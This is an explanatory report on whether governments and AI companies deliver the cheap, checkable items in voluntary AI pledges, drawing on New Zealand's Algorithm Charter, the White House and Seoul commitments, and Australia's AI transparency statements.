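# Do organizations deliver the cheapest concrete items in their voluntary AI pledges?

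## What voluntary AI pledges promise, and which items are cheap to deliver

Voluntary AI pledges are public promises that no law requires an organization to make or keep. Government agencies have signed them for the algorithms they use on the public, and companies have signed them for the systems they build, often at a government's invitation. Most pledges mix broad aims like fairness or safety with a few small tasks, such as naming a contact person, publishing a list, or posting a document by a certain date. Breaking a pledge carries no penalty of its own, so checking whether signatories kept their word falls largely to outsiders.

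Small tasks are a good place to start when checking whether organizations keep their AI pledges. A developer that falls short on making its models safe can answer that the problem is unsolved, or that experts disagree about what counts as safe. An agency that promised to name a contact person and never did can't give those answers, and difficulty and cost are weak excuses. An outsider can often check whether such a task was done in an afternoon. Whether missing a small task predicts larger failures is a separate question.

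An item is one thing that a signatory promises in a pledge. Delivering an item means doing what it describes, not just announcing that it will happen.

### Who signed what

In July 2020 New Zealand's government launched a charter for public agencies whose algorithms inform decisions about people. In *New Algorithm Charter a world-first* (2020), the Minister of Statistics, James Shaw, named 21 founding signatories, including Inland Revenue, the Ministry of Justice and the Department of Corrections. A later official list, on the New Zealand government's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* page, has 29. The New Zealand government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) groups its promises under six headings, from transparency to human oversight. Under the oversight heading, agencies promise to name a point of contact for public inquiries about algorithms and to provide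 a channel for challenging decisions. The drafters chose not to define "algorithm", and each agency rates its own algorithms on a risk matrix: the Charter "must" apply where the risk is high, "should" apply where it is moderate and "could" apply where it is low. Plain English documentation is not a firm promise, because it comes after the words "this may include".

Companies write corporate AI principles for themselves, whereas the other pledges involve a government or fellow signatories. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* (January 2026) reported that 38% of major technology companies publish such principles. Google's *AI Principles*, for example, commit the company to implementing "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", which is more a statement of values than a list of acts that anyone could check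 off. A company can also rewrite its principles alone, so anyone checking delivery has to say which version they are using. An earlier version of Google's principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported that the company had removed that passage.

The White House commitments date from July 2023, when seven companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight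 commitments. Companies promised:

- to attack their own models in search of faults, a practice known as red-teaming, and to bring in outside experts for it;
- to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- to protect unreleased models from theft;
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to make AI-generated audio and images recognizable;
- to publish a report with each significant new model;
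- to do research on harms to society;
- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

A scope clause limits items that mention particular models to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September signatories' clause instead refers to models more powerful than the company's own best, so nearly identical wording can commit two companies to different things.

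At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added names on 7 February 2025. The news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, bringing the total to 20.

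The signatories' central promise is to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, according to the full text in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if a model reaches stated danger levels. In the extreme case, the signatories also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those levels. The French summit opened in February 2025, so the four late signatories appeared on the list only days before the framework was due.

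### Cost and checkability

Items in these pledges vary in cost and checkability, which are only weakly related. Cost is whatever the signatory must spend or give up to deliver an item. Checkability is whether an outsider can use public evidence to answer yes or no when asked if the signatory delivered it.

New Zealand's contact point requires only a mailbox and a small part of one person's week. Members of the public can check that it exists by looking for the address or writing to the agency.

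An item can be just as cheap to deliver but too vague to check. In the last of the White House commitments, companies agree to support initiatives "helping citizens understand the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology". A web page or a short video would be enough under some readings. The White House never specified how many citizens a company should reach, or how much they should understand afterwards.

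Publishing the results of outside tests takes much more work, but readers can check whether the results are in the developer's report. The preamble to the White House text describes companies submitting their systems to external testing and making the results public, and the reports due with each new model are to include "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". To deliver in full, a developer has to recruit experts, give them time with the model before release, and publish the failures they find.

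Protecting model weights is the hard case on both scales, because the work is expensive and happens inside the company. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The White House signatories promised to limit access to staff who need it, run a program for detecting insider threats, and store the weights in an appropriately secure environment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed public account of these measures could help a thief.

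Some commitments are easier to check than others, and the study provides a rough measure of this. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's wording. Two of them separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator and initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores (75.6%). Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording and uneven company documents. For instance, "protecting children" could mean stopping a model from generating abuse material or supervising how young children use a chatbot.

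Some promises, such as the Seoul safety framework, are cheap to deliver at first but may be expensive to keep. Publishing a document by a deadline takes little more than staff time, and anyone can check that it exists. But a framework that sets real danger levels may later oblige the company to shelve a product, and it is very hard to tell from outside whether the company would do so.

An item is cheap only if it takes little money and staff time and exposes the signatory to little legal or commercial harm. Even a page that takes a day to write can fail this test. A developer that publishes a failed safety test gives evidence to anyone who later sues over the model, and an agency that lists its algorithms gives journalists and litigants a starting point for their inquiries. Disclosure can also weaken a company's competitive position, and the Seoul commitments allow for this by letting signatories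 withhold details that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A contact point clearly meets the definition, while a published list of algorithms meets it less clearly, at least for an agency with something embarrassing to include.

Other items serve the developer's own commercial interests. Developers announce what a new model can do because they want customers, and Wang and colleagues describe the promise to report capabilities as "clearly incentivized by market forces". A company that delivers such an item shows very little about its attitude to the pledge, since it would probably have published the same benchmark scores without the pledge. Failure to deliver such an item would be more informative, because it would be rather surprising. The Open Government Partnership, an alliance whose member governments publish action plans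 for more open administration, faces a similar problem. Under its *Independent Reporting Mechanism Procedures Manual* (2025), reviewers rate a commitment's potential as "unclear" if it merely continues existing practice with no sign of added value.

### Four verdicts, and what they do to a percentage

A checker checking one item for one signatory can reach four verdicts: public evidence shows that the signatory delivered, public evidence shows that it did not, there is no evidence either way, or the item does not apply to the signatory. For example, a promise to watermark images does not apply to a company whose models produce only text.

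Trackers, the studies and websites that record who has delivered what, broadly agree on how to count clear successes and clear failures, but differ on how to treat missing evidence and items that do not apply. Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards* describes how its researchers grade technology companies on free expression and privacy. They record "no" and "no disclosure found" as different answers, although both earn zero points, and they leave items that do not apply out of the average. Reviewers at the Open Government Partnership first check whether a commitment is verifiable as written, and do not assess it further if it is not. For verifiable commitments, they distinguish "No Evidence Available" from "Not Started". Before recording an absence of evidence, they must search the country's online repository and try to contact the responsible official at least twice, by two different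 means.

Wang and colleagues gave only scores of zero or one. A zero could mean that the company's documents fell short or that the search found nothing relevant. Companies with no audio or image models, such as Anthropic, received a one on watermarking by default. The researchers acknowledge that some companies may have kept commitments without publishing evidence, since they had promised to publish it only under the commitment on public reporting.

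These choices can change a result substantially. Suppose ten companies pledge to watermark the images their models generate. Four do it, two clearly do not, two make images but have published nothing about watermarking, and two make no images at all. Every row below uses these same facts.

| Silent companies count as | Companies that make no images count as | Sum | Delivery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
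| Not delivered | Not delivered | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Not delivered | Left out | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Not delivered | Delivered | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Left out | Left out | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Left out | Delivered | 6 of 8 | 75% |

Ranking Digital Rights' rules would give 50%, and the rules that Wang and colleagues applied to watermarking would give 60%. The effect also appears in real companies' scores. Wang and colleagues' average for the watermarking commitment was 92.2% across all 16 signatories, but 83.9% among the eight that make audio or visual models.

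Leaving out the companies that make no images is the easiest of these choices to defend, because they had nothing to deliver. Eight companies remain in the example. Four delivered and the results for two are unknown, so the true number is between four and six. A tracker that reports this range, or at least the number of unknowns, is more informative than one that reports only a single percentage.

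How much a lack of public evidence matters depends on the item. If a signatory promised to publish something, a careful search that finds nothing is good evidence of non-delivery, since a document the public cannot find does not fulfill the promise. If the promise concerned internal conduct, such as securing model weights, the lack of public evidence is very weak evidence of non-delivery. New Zealand's contact points fall in between. An agency could nominate an official without posting the name, which would fulfill the pledge on a literal reading but leave nothing to find on its website, so someone would have to ask the agency.

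## New Zealand's Algorithm Charter: contact points and published lists

In April 2024, a researcher asked agencies that had signed New Zealand's Algorithm Charter for information including their nominated contacts for public inquiries about algorithms. At least two ministries still had no contact, although the Charter was almost four years old.

### What the agencies signed

Under the six headings of the New Zealand government's text, agencies commit to:

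- explain clearly how algorithms inform their decisions;
- build a Māori perspective into algorithms, in line with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown;
- engage with people who have an interest in the algorithms, and consult those whom they affect;
- understand the limits of their data and manage bias;
- peer review algorithms regularly for unintended consequences;
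- keep humans in charge, which includes "nominating a point of contact for public inquiries about algorithms".

The contact point is the easiest promise on the list to keep. A plain-English account of the algorithms in use, which is optional, is probably the next easiest. Both are much easier than managing bias, which takes specialists many agencies don't have. Choosing a contact should have been simple, because the form that agencies sign has a space for the "senior manager responsible for algorithms". Any agency that filled it in had already picked someone whose office could take questions.

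The Charter has no definition of an algorithm, no deadline and no overseer, which makes delivery harder to judge. The drafters left out a definition because a very simple algorithm can do as much harm as a complex one, and they wanted agencies to focus on risk rather than technique. That is sensible for addressing harm, but an agency that wants to publish a complete list has to decide for itself what belongs on it.

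An earlier version of the Charter had a deadline of sorts. The government released a ten-point draft for public comment in October 2019, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches draft algorithm charter for government agencies* (2019). In data.govt.nz's *Report to the Minister of Statistics*, officials said they had changed the scope in response to comments, so that the Charter would apply to new algorithms at first and to all existing ones after five years. The final text has a risk matrix instead, and the only date in it is for a review of the Charter itself after twelve months. By July 2025, the five-year rule would have brought every algorithm in use under the Charter.

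*NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, by the law firm Buddle Findlay, traces the Charter's voluntary status to a February 2018 charter on accessible information. The firm says some agencies objected that they could not comply consistently with that charter because of the amount and kind of data they held. Officials made it voluntary rather than water it down, and the Algorithm Charter followed the same model. Making a charter voluntary is reasonable when its promises are ambitious, but that reasoning has little to do with contact points, which every agency could have provided under a binding rule.

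### The first-year review

Stats NZ, the national statistics office, developed the Charter and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review its first year. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* is dated 20 December 2021. Two consultants held interviews of about an hour with 14 agencies, which they chose as the most likely to have high-risk algorithms, and with about ten outside experts. They also sent short questionnaires to signatories that made little or no use of algorithms, to some agencies that had not signed, and to senior officials responsible for analytics. Stats NZ excluded the Charter's wording, voluntary nature, restriction to the public sector, outcomes and value for money from the review.

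Interviews like these are a good way to learn what agencies find hard, but not to find out how many delivered a particular item. The consultants did not check each signatory against each promise or count the agencies with a contact point. In their notes on human oversight, they describe agencies that had added human checks or chosen simpler models, but they do not mention contacts.

Some agencies had published lists of their algorithms online, and the consultants judged that most of them would not have done so without the Charter. Other agencies were only starting to take stock of their algorithms, or had decided to cover just a few examples. The consultants called public reporting "fragmented and incomplete" and thought most agencies had "a long way to go before becoming fully compliant".

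Two publications served as good examples. The Ministry of Justice had a web page listing its operational algorithms, with the purpose, users and assessed risk of each. The Police had commissioned a stocktake of their algorithms, released it on their website and used it to write a policy. The praise for the Police deserves somewhat less weight because Taylor Fry had carried out that stocktake itself, as New Zealand Police (2021) announced at the time, but the document is publicly available.

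The consultants suggested a public register of algorithms, updated yearly, and rated it four out of five for importance but only two for ease. They rated an oversight body four for importance and one for ease. At that point, nobody was responsible for overseeing the Charter. Stats NZ's role did not formally include compliance, and there were no sanctions or formal monitoring.

### Ten replies to one request

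New Zealand's Official Information Act lets anyone in the country ask an agency for information it holds. The researcher sent a seven-part request under the Act on 3 April 2024. Most parts concerned the Charter's harder promises, and the last was for any material setting out the agency's nominated contact.

The Ministry for the Environment (2024) replied that it had not decided which part of the ministry would handle its Charter work, and that it would publish a contact address as soon as it knew. It had not yet catalogued its algorithms, though it knew that local councils were using several of its models to make zoning decisions. In the Ministry for Pacific Peoples' *Response to an Official Information Act request* (2024), a deputy secretary explained that the ministry was working on recommendations from an audit of its record-keeping, and would then plan how to meet the Charter and nominate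 a contact. The ministry held no documents on any of the seven points.

Other answers are harder to classify. The New Zealand Defence Force (2024) gave the address of the team that handles all its official information requests and said the team would pass questions to a suitable expert. The Social Wellbeing Agency's *Official Information Act request* (2024) lists the contact point in a table of "the commitments we uphold" but names no one as the nominated contact. The analytics manager who signed the letter did offer a direct email address for further questions, and staff had met the researcher a week after the request arrived. The table also leaves out one of the Charter's six headings, on privacy, ethics and human rights. Staff at Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, consulted colleagues and searched the ministry's records but found nothing that matched the request (*Official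 Information Act request*, 2024).

Two agencies gave plain answers. The Public Service Commission provided an email address for inquiries about algorithms and said it used none. Te Hiringa Mahara, the Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission, named one of its directors as its contact in *Official information request for information* (2024), though it too had no algorithms that informed or made decisions.

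Three more agencies responded, but it is unknown whether they named a contact. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state accident insurer, released documents it considered relevant, according to its *Your Official Information Act request* (2024). The Ministry of Transport described its formal documentation as "limited" and relied on guidance from Stats NZ and the privacy commissioner. LINZ, the government's land information agency, posted a notice saying that its reply covered its current procedure and its future approach to algorithms.

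| Agency | Date of reply | Contact for inquiries about algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Te Puni Kōkiri | 24 April 2024 | None given |
| Te Hiringa Mahara | 29 April 2024 | A named director |
| Ministry for the Environment | 1 May 2024 | None yet; address to follow |
| Ministry for Pacific Peoples | 2 May 2024 | None yet; nomination to follow |
| New Zealand Defence Force | May 2024 | General mailbox for information requests |
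| Social Wellbeing Agency | 9 May 2024 | Item listed as upheld, no nominee identified |
| ACC | 9 May 2024 | Unknown |
| Public Service Commission | 2024 | An email address |
| Ministry of Transport | Unknown | Unknown |
| LINZ | Unknown | Unknown |

On a strict reading, two of the seven agencies with known answers had delivered a contact point. On a generous one, four had, counting the Defence Force's mailbox and the Social Wellbeing Agency's analytics manager. The two ministries that promised a contact later had clearly not delivered. Te Puni Kōkiri probably hadn't either, but the researcher asked for documents, and an agency can have a contact without a document about it.

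The two agencies that answered plainly had the least to ask about. The Ministry for the Environment's models help councils decide what people may build and where, but it had nobody to take questions.

These ten replies are a partial, non-random sample of the 29 signatories. Agencies choose which replies to post online, and some, like Te Puni Kōkiri, post only those they think are of high public interest. The sample leans toward agencies with few algorithms. Six of the ten replies came from signatories that Taylor Fry had sent a questionnaire because they made little or no use of algorithms. Only two, from ACC and the Social Wellbeing Agency, came from its group of 14 likely high-risk users. Corrections, Inland Revenue and the Police are missing from the table and may well have done better.

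### Looking for the published lists

*Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026), a white paper from Victoria University of Wellington, is the fullest later check. It describes a search for the word "algorithm" on every signatory's website in December 2025. The search found one agency-wide list that an agency had compiled itself, the Ministry of Justice's. The paper also reports that no agency had published a completed algorithm impact assessment, a structured account of whom an algorithm affects and what could go wrong. Two years earlier, Stats NZ had released a toolkit for writing them.

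Bocacao did this keyword search alone, and nobody appears to have repeated it. Bocacao works at ACC, a signatory, but the search found no list there either, so loyalty to an employer is unlikely to explain the result. A bigger concern is that the search could have missed lists, because an agency might call its systems "models" or "automated decisions", or include the list deep in a long PDF.

The Police published their stocktake in July 2021, along with a 53-page inventory of police technology. RNZ (2021), the public broadcaster, reported that the stocktake identified ten algorithms, in use or in development, as carrying the most risk. A New Zealand Police web page on new technologies includes the report, and another has an item from April 2024 on a proposed trial of two algorithms for geographic profiling. So at least two signatories had published an agency-wide stocktake, not one. Bocacao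 may have excluded the Police because consultants did the work, or the search may have missed it. The stocktake was also more than four years old by December 2025, so the public could learn little from it about which algorithms the Police were using by then.

Correcting the count from one to two changes little. A fair percentage would exclude agencies that have no algorithms to list, such as the Public Service Commission, but nobody has published a count of those. In May 2024 the Ministry for the Environment expected to start its catalogue that month and intended to publish it on its website. The search did not find it nineteen months later, so it is doubtful that the ministry had kept its word.

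A central list might make up for the missing agency lists, and Bocacao and colleagues report that the Government Chief Digital Officer has committed to a central AI register by 2027. The Officer's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027* describes a "centralised hub for the efficient sharing of AI resources by agencies", which will include AI registries. Officials could deliver this hub without making it public. It is also unclear whether the hub would include older algorithms that nobody calls AI, such as the scoring formulas that the Charter was largely about.

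The government already collects much of the information. The Department of Internal Affairs reported that 70 agencies described 272 uses of AI in a 2025 survey, up from 108 the year before, when only about half as many agencies took part. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Research — AI in the public service* page has highlights from each yearly survey through 2026. Publishing an entry for each system would take more work than publishing highlights, but agencies have already done the first part by reporting their uses centrally. The Institute of Directors' *The next phase of public sector AI* suggests that large agencies consider publishing their own registers by the end of 2026, with a senior owner for every system. Such a register would provide the list and largely meet the need for a contact point.

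The Charter itself has changed little. In June 2026 the *Algorithm charter* page on data.govt.nz still carried a last-reviewed date of June 2023 and still described Stats NZ as "now commencing work" on the findings of the 2021 review. Stats NZ had already done some of that work. In 2023 it set up a group where signatories could share their experience, and that December it released the impact assessment toolkit. Bocacao and colleagues sorted the review's practical suggestions into seven groups and judged two complete, two partly done and three without any public sign of progress. The last three included the public register and the oversight body.

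The group for comparing notes also served a second voluntary pledge. The Public Service Commission explained in its reply that the government, as a member of the Open Government Partnership, had undertaken in its fourth action plan to "improve transparency and accountability of algorithm use across government". An agency could satisfy that wording by holding a meeting or by publishing a full register, so a reviewer has much less to check than with the Charter's promise of a contact.

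Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, reported that the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, a Charter signatory, dropped work on an AI policy in March 2026, after staff and their union had sent in almost 90 submissions. The ministry wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology. This did not breach the Charter, which does not require an AI policy. But requesting information from an agency is slower than reading a page on its website, and the public learned of the decision only through a request that the ministry took more than 100 working days to answer, five times as long as it should have.

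### Weighing the agencies' explanations

In Taylor Fry's review on data.govt.nz, agencies said they were unsure what the Charter covered, had too few experts and largely worked alone. These complaints all have some merit. Some agencies had hundreds of processes to sort through and could not tell whether an ordinary business rule counted as an algorithm. There were few experts on Māori data, and agencies kept going back to the same people, often without paying them. Writing plain-English descriptions took considerable effort, and some agencies worried that explaining how they detect crime would help people evade detection.

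Staff at the Social Wellbeing Agency asked Stats NZ which algorithms the Charter covered and learned that each signatory could decide for itself. An internal memo, which the agency has released, then advised that the agency need not formally apply the Charter wherever at least two people stood between an algorithm and a decision, one to write the advice and another to act on it. That put most of the agency's work outside the Charter. The memo supported applying a separate data policy, as broader and better explained, so this was hardly an attempt to escape all rules. But a signatory that can set its own scope can shrink its list of algorithms to almost nothing and still say that it complies.

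These are decent reasons for an incomplete list, though the complaint about working alone was weaker by the time the researcher wrote, because the group for sharing advice had already met several times. They are weak reasons for having no contact, since an official can receive a question and find the right colleague to answer it without a definition of an algorithm or training in statistics. Te Hiringa Mahara named a director as its contact even though it had no decision-making algorithms to discuss.

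The Ministry for the Environment had a better argument than most. A contact person is of little use if the agency has no catalogue, because that person can't say what the agency uses. Choosing the team before advertising its address also makes some sense. But the ministry could have posted a temporary address and changed it later, and even questions it couldn't answer would have shown which models worried people. The Ministry for Pacific Peoples could fairly put its record-keeping audit ahead of a voluntary charter, but it is less clear why choosing one person had to wait for the audit work to finish.

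An agency could also argue, on a narrow reading of the charter, that it needs no public contact if it has no high-risk algorithms. Neither ministry made this argument, and both said they would nominate someone. An agency that has not catalogued its algorithms also cannot credibly say that none are high-risk. Even a completed rating is not conclusive, since some agencies told Taylor Fry that another agency had underestimated the risk of an important algorithm.

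The work involved does not explain much either. Most signatories told the consultants that the Charter was not a significant burden. The clearest exception was an agency that had not signed, a sophisticated user of algorithms that feared it lacked the resources to comply in full. It had tried to estimate the work before committing, though the consultants suspected that its estimate was too high. For the signatories without a contact, the most likely explanation is that nobody made the task a priority. The Charter set no deadline, and no one in government was checking.

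## Government disclosure rules without penalties

Australia required most federal agencies to appoint an official accountable for their use of AI, and to publish a short statement about that use by 28 February 2025. Agencies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

Australian agencies were required to publish, whereas New Zealand ministries chose to sign a pledge to provide a contact point. The comparison is still useful because the tasks are about equally small and neither government punishes agencies for skipping them. If Australian agencies delivered much more often, likely reasons include the order itself, the deadline, and the fact that one office was tracking compliance.

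### The February 2025 deadline

The rule comes from a 2024 policy of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on technology and sets technology standards for it. The policy binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. It only encourages government corporations to comply, and it exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) explain in *AI Transparency in Practice* that the policy sets no consequences for breach. Courts would probably not impose any, because they are reluctant to grant a remedy when an agency has broken a policy rather than a law.

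Writing a statement takes little work. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a median length of 498 words across 101 statements. The DTA also publishes a model statement, which many agencies adopt almost in full, according to *APS AI Tracker* (Swift, 2025).

Even so, many agencies were late. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reported that 55 agencies met the deadline. *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline*, from the news site InnovationAus, reported that almost 40% of the nearly 100 agencies bound by the requirement had missed it. The DTA's records give a date of 21 July 2025 for the statement of the Australian National Audit Office, which audits the rest of the government. That is almost five months after the deadline, though the date may be that of a later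 version.

A footnote to the DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements* gives one reason for the delays. Because of "administrative issues", the DTA did not tell a small number of agencies about the rule until 26 March. Two of them, the boards that set accounting and auditing standards, complied the next day, so their only obstacle was not having been told. But most of the late agencies knew about the rule and still missed the deadline.

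### How many agencies complied

Six months after the deadline, Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025) searched for the statements of 224 agencies. *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* reports their early results. They easily found only 29 statements, and a deeper search brought the total to 101, or about 45%.

The percentage was low largely because the denominator was too broad. No public list of bound agencies existed, so the researchers used a list of federal bodies from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the regulator for privacy and freedom of information. It included corporations and defence bodies that the policy did not bind, and the Attorney-General as an individual office-holder. The researchers warned at the time that some of the 224 bodies had no duty to publish. Their 45% is therefore a poor measure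 of compliance, though it fairly reflects how many federal bodies had a statement.

For the full study, the researchers searched in two stages. They first wrote code to run Google searches across government websites, roughly as a technically skilled member of the public might. They then matched 198 bodies to their official websites and searched each site, first automatically and then by hand. They trusted the second search more because it tied every statement to a particular body and excluded the courts and parliamentary offices that the first had picked up.

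The DTA contacted the researchers after the early results appeared, and in November 2025 it gave them a list of 92 entities, without links to their statements. The researchers understood this to be a full list of the bodies the DTA considered bound by the policy, all of which it considered compliant. After checking the list against their own data, they had 110 statements, some of them voluntary. They could not find statements for 30 bodies that might be within the policy's scope, including the Reserve Bank, the Human Rights Commission and the National Disability Insurance Agency.

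The DTA and the researchers disagree about which agencies the policy bound. According to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), a release from the researchers' own centre, the DTA considers all 30 out of scope. The DTA is probably right about some of them, since Information Age had already reported that the policy only encouraged the disability insurance agency to comply. Weatherall and colleagues said only that the 30 were potentially in scope, though they thought at least some, such as the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, should be bound.

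But the DTA's list had problems too. It included a preventive health agency that closed in 2014, for which the researchers found neither a statement nor a website. More seriously, the researchers describe the same list both as the entities with published statements and as the entities the DTA considers bound. If the DTA built its list of bound agencies from the statements it had received, every agency on the list would count as compliant. The OAIC's list was no better, since it left out the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

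Other counts also depend heavily on which bodies they include. Pan and colleagues started from the government directory, excluded defence and intelligence bodies, and found statements for 101 of the remaining 173. The Cybernetic Studio at the Australian National University uses an automated tracker to check the statements daily. In June 2026, its *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* covered 126 agencies, of which 112 had published statements, three had not and 11 were exempt.

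| Count | Date | Bodies counted | With a statement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bello y Villarino and colleagues | October 2025 | 224 | 101 | 45% |
| Pan and colleagues | November 2025 | 173 | 101 | 58% |
| DTA | November 2025 | 92 | 92 | 100% |
| DTA | March 2026 | 94 | 94 | 100% |
| Cybernetic Studio, without exempt bodies | June 2026 | 115 | 112 | 97% |

The number of statements is nearly the same in every row, but the third row has less than half as many bodies as the first. Adding all 30 disputed bodies to the DTA's 92 would put compliance in late 2025 at about 75%. That is close to a worst case, since at least one of the 30 was not bound by the rule. So between three-quarters and all of the bound agencies had published by then, compared with about 60% on deadline day.

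### What agencies put in their statements

An agency can publish a statement on time and still tell the public almost nothing. One member of Weatherall's team read all 110 statements. In 14, the agency reported using no AI, and in five more the reader could not tell whether the agency used it. The online safety regulator, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions", which could describe current practice or a plan.

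The accountable official is the closest match to New Zealand's contact point. Eleven statements did not mention appointing one, and eight of those came from agencies that were using AI. Another seven reported an appointment but gave no role or contact details. These agencies may well have appointed someone and told only the DTA. Mallesons' *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*, a law firm's review, notes that the standard did not explicitly require agencies to publish who the official was. But the standard did require an overview of how the agency was complying with the policy, and that overview is incomplete without the appointment, which was one of the policy's only two mandatory requirements.

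Nineteen statements repeated or paraphrased a sentence from the standard about the public's contact with AI. The Treasury, for instance, wrote that it "does not use AI in ways that the public may directly interact with" or feel significant effects from, "without human intervention". Readers can't tell whether the public never encounters the Treasury's AI or encounters it with an official involved. Weatherall and colleagues blame the standard for combining three questions: whether people interact with the AI, whether it affects them significantly, and whether a human reviews the result. Fourteen agencies did not address human oversight at all, and the seven of them that were using AI have less of an excuse than the Treasury, which provided what the standard called for.

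Pan and colleagues sorted every sentence in their 101 statements by topic. About 98% of the statements included update information, such as a date, and 94% gave contact information. Only 80% covered the areas of work in which the agency used AI, and 74% covered how that use affected the public. The standard required all four. Agencies most reliably included the items that are quick to write and reveal nothing embarrassing. The 74% figure also overstates how many statements gave useful information about effects on the public, because the method counts any sentence on the topic, however uninformative.

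Contact points were much less common in New Zealand, where at most four of the seven agencies with known answers had provided one. But the Australian figure covers only agencies that had published a statement, and any agency that started from the DTA's model had a prompt for a contact point to fill in.

Pan and colleagues think the statements do a reasonable job of showing who is responsible for AI in an agency, and that critics expect technical detail from a document with a different purpose. But Weatherall and colleagues conclude that the statements are unlikely to increase public trust or make agencies accountable. Their test is fairer because the DTA's stated aim is to help the public understand how agencies use AI. Pan and colleagues' own results support the criticism, since they found that a typical statement takes a college-level education to read comfortably, although the standard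 calls for plain language.

Copying makes the statements even less informative. Cybernetic Studio ranks the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's statement as the most templated, with no unique text. But according to Cybernetic Studio's *About this tracker*, the software detects shared passages but does not establish who copied whom, so a statement also scores as less original when other agencies copy from it. The tracker has recorded 436 changes to the statements since November 2025, so at least some agencies revise them, although website redesigns can also be counted as changes.

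### A legal duty with vaguer wording

Many government decisions that affect people don't involve AI as agencies define it. A program that calculates a benefit payment from a fixed formula is automated, but an agency may not count it as AI. The Australian Taxation Office, for example, does not count rules-based analytics. Agencies can therefore leave such programs out of their transparency statements, even though the programs can do serious harm. In the Robodebt scheme, the government used automated income averaging to claim money back from welfare recipients, and a royal commission found that the scheme did not comply with social security law.

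OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* examines this gap. In October 2025 the regulator's staff searched the websites of 23 agencies legally authorized to automate decisions. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish their decision-making powers and practices, so this duty is in statute, unlike the DTA's. The duty also has some force, because a person must not suffer harm from an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided that harm by knowing about the rule.

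All 23 agencies had published the general information that the Act requires, but only four (17%) disclosed in it that they automated decisions. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. No agency had published a policy on automated decisions.

The 17% disclosure rate includes agencies that had authority to automate decisions but may not have used it. The staff did not ask the agencies. They looked for outside evidence of automation, such as news articles and independent reviews, and found it for two agencies that had disclosed nothing. Together with the four that had disclosed, that makes six known users. The other 17 agencies may have had nothing to report. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* names the four that disclosed as the tax office, Services Australia, and the departments of veterans' affairs and health.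 It also describes a regulator that denied, in its AI statement, using AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could be true if a fee calculator isn't AI, but it would mislead someone who read nothing else.

The Act predates most of this technology, and the OAIC's guidelines did not expressly list automated decisions among the things to publish, though the OAIC now plans to add them. Agencies fully met the part of the duty that called for a familiar document, but compliance was patchy where they had to interpret what was required. The technology agency's policy has less legal force than a statute, but it specified exactly what to post and by when, which may have mattered more.

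### Registers in other countries

Britain comes closest to a before-and-after test because its scheme was first voluntary and then mandatory. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) counted fewer than ten registered tools in 2022, when the scheme was voluntary, in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, without penalties, and the total reached roughly eighty by 2025.

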